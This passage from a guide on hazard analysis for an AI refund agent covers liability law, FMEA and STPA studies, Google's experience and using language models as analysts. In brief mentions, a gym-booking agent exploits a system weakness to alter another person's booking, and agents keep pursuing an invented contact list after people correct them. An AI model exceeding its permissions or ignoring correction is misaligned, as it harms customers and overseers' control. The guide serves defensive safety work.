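These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

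Refunding kettles isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so probably none of these duties would apply to the shop's agent. A separate rule requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The refund agent writes to customers in the shop's name, so the shop should make sure the emails say they come from an AI.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale or into use after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes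 proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company without usable traces may therefore struggle to defend itself.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses, so Daniel would have to rely on consumer or contract law to recover his $150. The directive could apply if a faulty agent advised a customer to keep using a kettle with a damaged cable and the kettle caused a fire.

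*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is closer to the shop's situation. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, which contradicted the policy elsewhere on the website. The airline refused the discount and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

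The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, while an agent can send money. But the tribunal's reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a promise the refund agent emails to a customer. A shop that defended itself by saying the agent wrote the email would be making much the same argument as the airline.

A later ruling, *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), concerned the supplier. A job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him. A federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent (in the legal sense of someone who acts for another), because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. The court had not decided whether any discrimination took place, but the ruling suggests that an integrator whose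 software makes decisions for its clients can't assume that only the clients will be sued.

None of this determines how the shop and the integrator divide the cost. If the shop pays Daniel and then wants its $150 back from the integrator, the outcome will depend largely on whether the contract required the email check.

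## Judging whether the analysis is good enough

The shop now has a map, a register of decision rights, a failure worksheet, a list of safety constraints and an accountability table. These can all be complete and still miss an important failure, so somebody who didn't take part in the analysis should review it before deployment.

### Following each loss to an owner

The reviewer writes their own list of serious losses before reading the team's. For each loss, they look for the constraint that should prevent it, the control that enforces the constraint, a test of that control and a person who owns it. Here are some invented results:

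| Loss | Constraint | Control | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer never gets money the shop owes | Pay or pass the claim to staff within three days | A timer sends unfinished claims to staff | Stall a claim and see whether staff receive it | Head of customer service |
| The shop compensates a customer twice | No refund for an item already refunded or replaced | One compensation entry in each order record | Request a refund and a replacement at the same moment | Missing |
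| A stranger learns a customer's address | Order details go only to the customer who placed the order | The order tool compares email addresses | Missing | Developer of the order tool |
| A damaged kettle injures a customer after the agent advised them to keep using it | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The compensation entry has no owner because the warehouse and customer service both use it, and each assumes the other maintains it. The last row is empty because the team thought of the agent as something that pays refunds and never listed an injury as a loss.

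The test should bypass the agent. If a tester asks the agent to refund an order twice and it declines, the tester learns only that the agent behaved well that time. Calling `issue_refund` directly shows whether the payment tool would have blocked the second refund.

The reviewer then looks for irreversible actions that no person or rule can stop. A $60 refund needs nobody's approval, but it must pass several fixed rules. Emails are less well protected. A rule blocks any refund email without a payment number, but only a second model checks all other emails, so advice about a damaged kettle could reach the customer without being checked by a person or a rule. The reviewer should also check that the map gives a deadline for undoing each reversible action.

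### A second team on a sample

Two careful teams can analyse the same process and list different failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the work of two hospital teams that separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures very differently, so they would have spent money on different problems.

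The two teams agreed much better on the map. Both identified the same main steps, and these matched what a researcher saw while following pharmacists on their rounds. The teams came from different hospitals in one NHS trust, so a few of the differences may reflect local practice.

The shop can test its analysis by having a second team repeat part of it using the map, the policies and the tool descriptions, but not the worksheet. A sample is enough, such as the two irreversible actions and one other step chosen at random, and repeating everything would take much longer. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) had two independent teams of pharmacists analyse how a hospital dispensed medicines, and the teams' work took two months.

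The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. If one team finds *a* failures, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

*a* × *b* ÷ *c*

In the hospital study, the second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If the 50 failures the second team found were also 34% of all failures, the total would be about 147. The two teams listed 83 different failures between them, so they would have missed about 64.

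This estimate is too low if some failures are obvious to everyone, because those inflate the overlap. It is too high if the teams describe the same failure in different words and nobody notices. It is still useful for deciding whether to keep looking. Suppose the shop's teams find 20 and 15 failures, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25 of an estimated 30. If only five are in common, they have found 30 of an estimated 60, so the shop should look again at every step before deployment.

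### Comparing predictions with simulated runs

A second team may miss the same risks as the first. Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Of the nine that weren't, seven involved doses patients never received.

The teams' scores didn't match the incident reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. We can't tell from these reports who was right, since staff probably don't report every mistake, and 22 incidents are very few. But the missing doses are a useful warning that omissions are easy to overlook, because there is no action to examine. For the refund agent, the equivalent is never replying to a customer.

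The shop has no incidents before deployment, so it has to use simulated claims. Suppose 500 of them produce 40 failures. Someone who hasn't read the worksheet should describe each failure first, because a person who knows the rows will tend to fit every failure into one of them. The reviewer then matches the descriptions to the rows.

If 31 failures match the worksheet, the other nine deserve the most attention. If eight of those nine involve customers who sent a second message before the agent had answered the first, the worksheet is probably missing one row, not eight. A predicted failure that never appears should stay on the worksheet, because 500 claims are too few to rule it out. The live agent will handle that many in half a day.

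### FMEA and STPA on the same system

In an experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, students found more safety requirements with STPA than with FMEA for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. The students had little or no experience with either method and found neither significantly easier to use or understand. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner scored each method by how many different requirements it produced, and didn't test whether the extra requirements would have prevented any accidents.

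By contrast, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found that the two methods gave similar results. They applied FMEA to a system that brakes a car before a collision, and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. The similarity may be because they used a broad form of FMEA, which gave every component a function and considered software defects, faulty interfaces, timing and security. An FMEA that considered only broken parts would probably have found much less. The comparison was qualitative and covered only one system, so it can't show that the methods are equally good in general.

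*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* says that the two methods look at distinct aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies. This supports using both methods on the refund agent's irreversible actions. The method may matter less than who does the analysis, because two teams using the same method identified only 17 failures in common.

### Google's experience with STPA

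The most relevant experience with ordinary software comes from Google, which first used STPA in 2020. Google says each analysis takes engineer-weeks of work, and its analyses of some of its most complex systems have found hundreds of ways something could go wrong.

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes an analysis of a program that adds road closures to Google Maps. The program received a file of current closures, compared it with the previous file and added whatever was new. Suppose it fails to add the closure of 25th Street. The next file also lists 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and never tries again, and drivers keep heading for the closed street. The program should have compared each new file with the map.

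In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says everyone had approved this design. He asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time, and they found about three such gaps before anyone had written the code. Klein and colleagues put the effort at 26 engineer-hours and roughly estimate that fixing the problems in a running system would have taken months.

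The trouble starts with a failed attempt to update the map, although they present this as a case in which no component failed. An FMEA that asked what happens after a failed update might therefore have found the problem too. The example is good evidence that a short, structured discussion can find serious faults in an already approved design, but it is weaker evidence for STPA in particular.

Google also ranks its findings differently from the original method, which expects engineers to deal with all of them. Google's engineers consider how many ways a loss can happen and how much each remedy costs. This suits a company that can't fix everything, but it could delay fixing a severe problem because the remedy is expensive, so the shop should still put severity first.

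Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that people needed time and expert guidance to draw useful control structures, and that most workshop attendees didn't go on to analyse their own systems. He also writes that teams new to STPA often discover missing feedback. If nobody at the shop has experience of STPA, it could start by looking for that.

These accounts come from Google, which promotes the method, and they include no comparison with similar teams that used something else. More importantly, the evidence so far comes from hospitals, vehicles and conventional software, and none of these studies tested whether FMEA or STPA finds the failures of a language-model agent. The calendar agent and the trail-recommending chatbot are closer to the shop's case, but they are worked examples, and nobody compared their predicted failures with what happened in use. The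 shop can reasonably expect the methods to help with agents, because agents also use tools, permissions and feedback, but it shouldn't assume any particular success rate.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can produce a hazard list quickly. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse their trail-recommending chatbot. GPT-4o suggested many of the 145 losses they identified for 20 groups of people, then analysed all the losses in a few minutes for under $2, producing 1,159 hazards. At 20 seconds each, just reading them would take a person more than six hours.

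The researchers supervised the model as it merged these into 50. One of the 50 is that the system lacks a central dashboard, which is a missing feature rather than a state that leads to harm. Fifty is also far more than the ten or so that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Hong and colleagues say developers must judge which suggestions are relevant and important.

Models have done worse when working alone. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause trouble. ChatGPT's answers were generally more complete and closer to the requested format, but neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious weakness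 in STPA, because each step depends on the one before. Newer models may be better at this.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that gives the model less freedom. Ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of a controller, an action and one of the four kinds of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed. The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email while its checks show errors, unless an engineer overrides it and records a reason.

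The researchers applied STPA to the tool itself and derived 29 principles. Of these, 21 cover the analysis the tool writes, and eight cover the system around it, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. They then had the tool analyse its own design. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight system principles. A weaker pair recovered 12 analysis principles and three system principles, so the choice of model makes a large difference.

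A program awarded these scores by searching the text for certain wording, so they show that the tool mentioned a principle, not that its analysis was sound. The tool mentioned the most hazards of AI tools when its instructions contained no principles. In an earlier test, coverage seemed to jump to 100%, but the jump disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled conditions. The researchers had also already derived the principles that the tool recovered, so the scores don't show whether it would find a failure that people had missed.

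A model is most useful to the shop after the team has written its own list of hazards, because seeing a list of 1,159 hazards first discourages people from thinking of another. The model can then suggest additions, and people can decide which are real, which are duplicates and which losses matter. It should preferably be a different model from the one that runs the refund agent.

### When the system differs from its design

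Reviewing the documents can't reveal that the developers never built a connection included in the design. The experiment by Boston and colleagues shows how much damage this can do, because planted errors made no difference to the monitoring results. The audit system processed 120 invented sets of documents, 100 of which had one planted error each, such as a wrong total or dates in an impossible order. It also processed clean versions of those 100, for a total of 220 runs.

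The system had two known faults in how its parts fitted together. It read every document as an invoice. The part that was supposed to compare documents never received any, yet it reported "pass" every time.

A diagram of the intended system would presumably have shown an arrow from the documents to the comparison step, and a design review would have found nothing wrong with it. The steady "pass" results would also have been misleading, because they looked like those of a working check.

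The same thing could happen to the refund agent. Suppose the developers forget to send photographs to the model that validates refunds. The model might approve every plausible claim, and the event tree would still show it catching 80% of the errors.

The shop can use this experiment's paired design. For each check, the tester runs a claim twice, once as normal and once with an obvious fault, such as a photograph of a toaster in a claim for a kettle. If the check gives the same answer both times, either it isn't working or it isn't receiving the photograph. One pair per check is enough to find a connection that always fails, but finding one that fails only sometimes takes more pairs, so the tester should include a long message and an order with several items.

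Boston and colleagues limit their finding in a similar way. They expect complete masking only when a fault affects every input alike. If a fault affected only long documents, errors in the short ones would still be visible. They also studied only one system, whose faults they already knew.

Faults in a simulation can produce findings that have nothing to do with the agent. Of the 243 findings that the researchers' rules sent to people, 220 came from a single warning that documents were missing in every run. The simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS, so it expected 20 documents when there were only 10. The other 23 findings were about the system. The reviewer should therefore check whether the agent or the test caused a failure before adding a row to the worksheet.

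### Which record would have held the cause?

The reviewer can also take an incident from another organisation and ask where its cause would have appeared in the shop's own documents. Google describes a 2021 incident involving a program that reduced the computing quotas of services that consistently used less than they were allowed. The figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a new quota below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before applying the change so that somebody could intervene, but nobody was told the change was pending, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

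Two of the shop's records can cover this. Filling in the STPA table of the feedback each controller relies on should have prompted someone to ask what happens if the usage figure is wrong. The accountability table records whether the person who can stop a failure would hear about it in time. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a large refund that waits overnight for approval and then goes through because the request never reached a manager.

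Incidents with language-model agents are harder to place in the analysis. In the gym-booking case, "change someone else's booking" clearly belongs in the table that compares what an agent can do with what the rules allow. But the agent used a weakness in the booking system, so an engineer who tried only the normal functions might have entered "no" under "can the agent do it?" The analysis would have recorded the cause only if someone had tried to misuse the tool.

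In the AI Village case, a dependency map would have shown that the agents shared files and might trust them. But the agents kept searching for the invented contact list even after people corrected them, so recording the risk would have achieved little without a control that made them drop the false belief.

Reviewers who know what caused a past incident can easily find a row in the analysis where it fits, so they may be too confident that the method would have caught it. A fairer test is to give only the original design to somebody who hasn't heard of the incident and ask for the ten most serious risks. If the real cause isn't among them, the method could have recorded the cause but probably wouldn't have led anyone to fix it. The same caution applies to a list of hundreds of scenarios, since a long enough list will contain almost any later incident.

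### Changes that require a new analysis

An analysis describes one version of the agent. Hong and colleagues identified upgrading a model without thorough analysis as an unsafe action in its own right, because developers may trust the new version without checking how it works with the rest of the system. The shop should reopen the analysis after any of these changes:

| Change | Example of a new risk | What to redo first |
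|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The agent stops asking for photographs of late claims | Simulated runs, and the occurrence and detection scores |
| New tool | A voucher tool compensates customers without using the compensation entry | Map, decision rights and unsafe actions |
| Wider permission | The refund limit rises to $500, but the approval screen stays the same | Exposure calculation and checkpoints |
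| New memory source | The agent reads old chats, including a customer's false claim that a manager approved a refund | Walkthrough and the path of untrusted data |
| New connected system | A marketing program reads refund notes and stops sending offers to Maria | Dependency map and accountability table |

When something changes, the team can mark the change on the map and follow the arrows from there instead of starting over. But a new model can affect every decision the agent makes, so the team needs to repeat the whole set of simulated claims.

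Some of these changes happen without the shop's knowledge. A supplier may update the model, or the marketing department may connect its program to the order records without telling anyone. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* records the model and a digital fingerprint of its governing principles with every analysis, so that people can later detect an unannounced change. The shop can do the same for the refund agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions, and set the deployment system to block the agent from starting if any of them differs from the version the reviewer approved. The shop can also require the agent owner's approval before any new program can read the order records.

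Small changes can also add up. Ten edits to the refund policy might each look harmless but together double the number of claims the agent pays. The agent's authority to pay refunds already expires after 90 days, so the head of customer service could require a test on a new set of simulated claims before renewing it.
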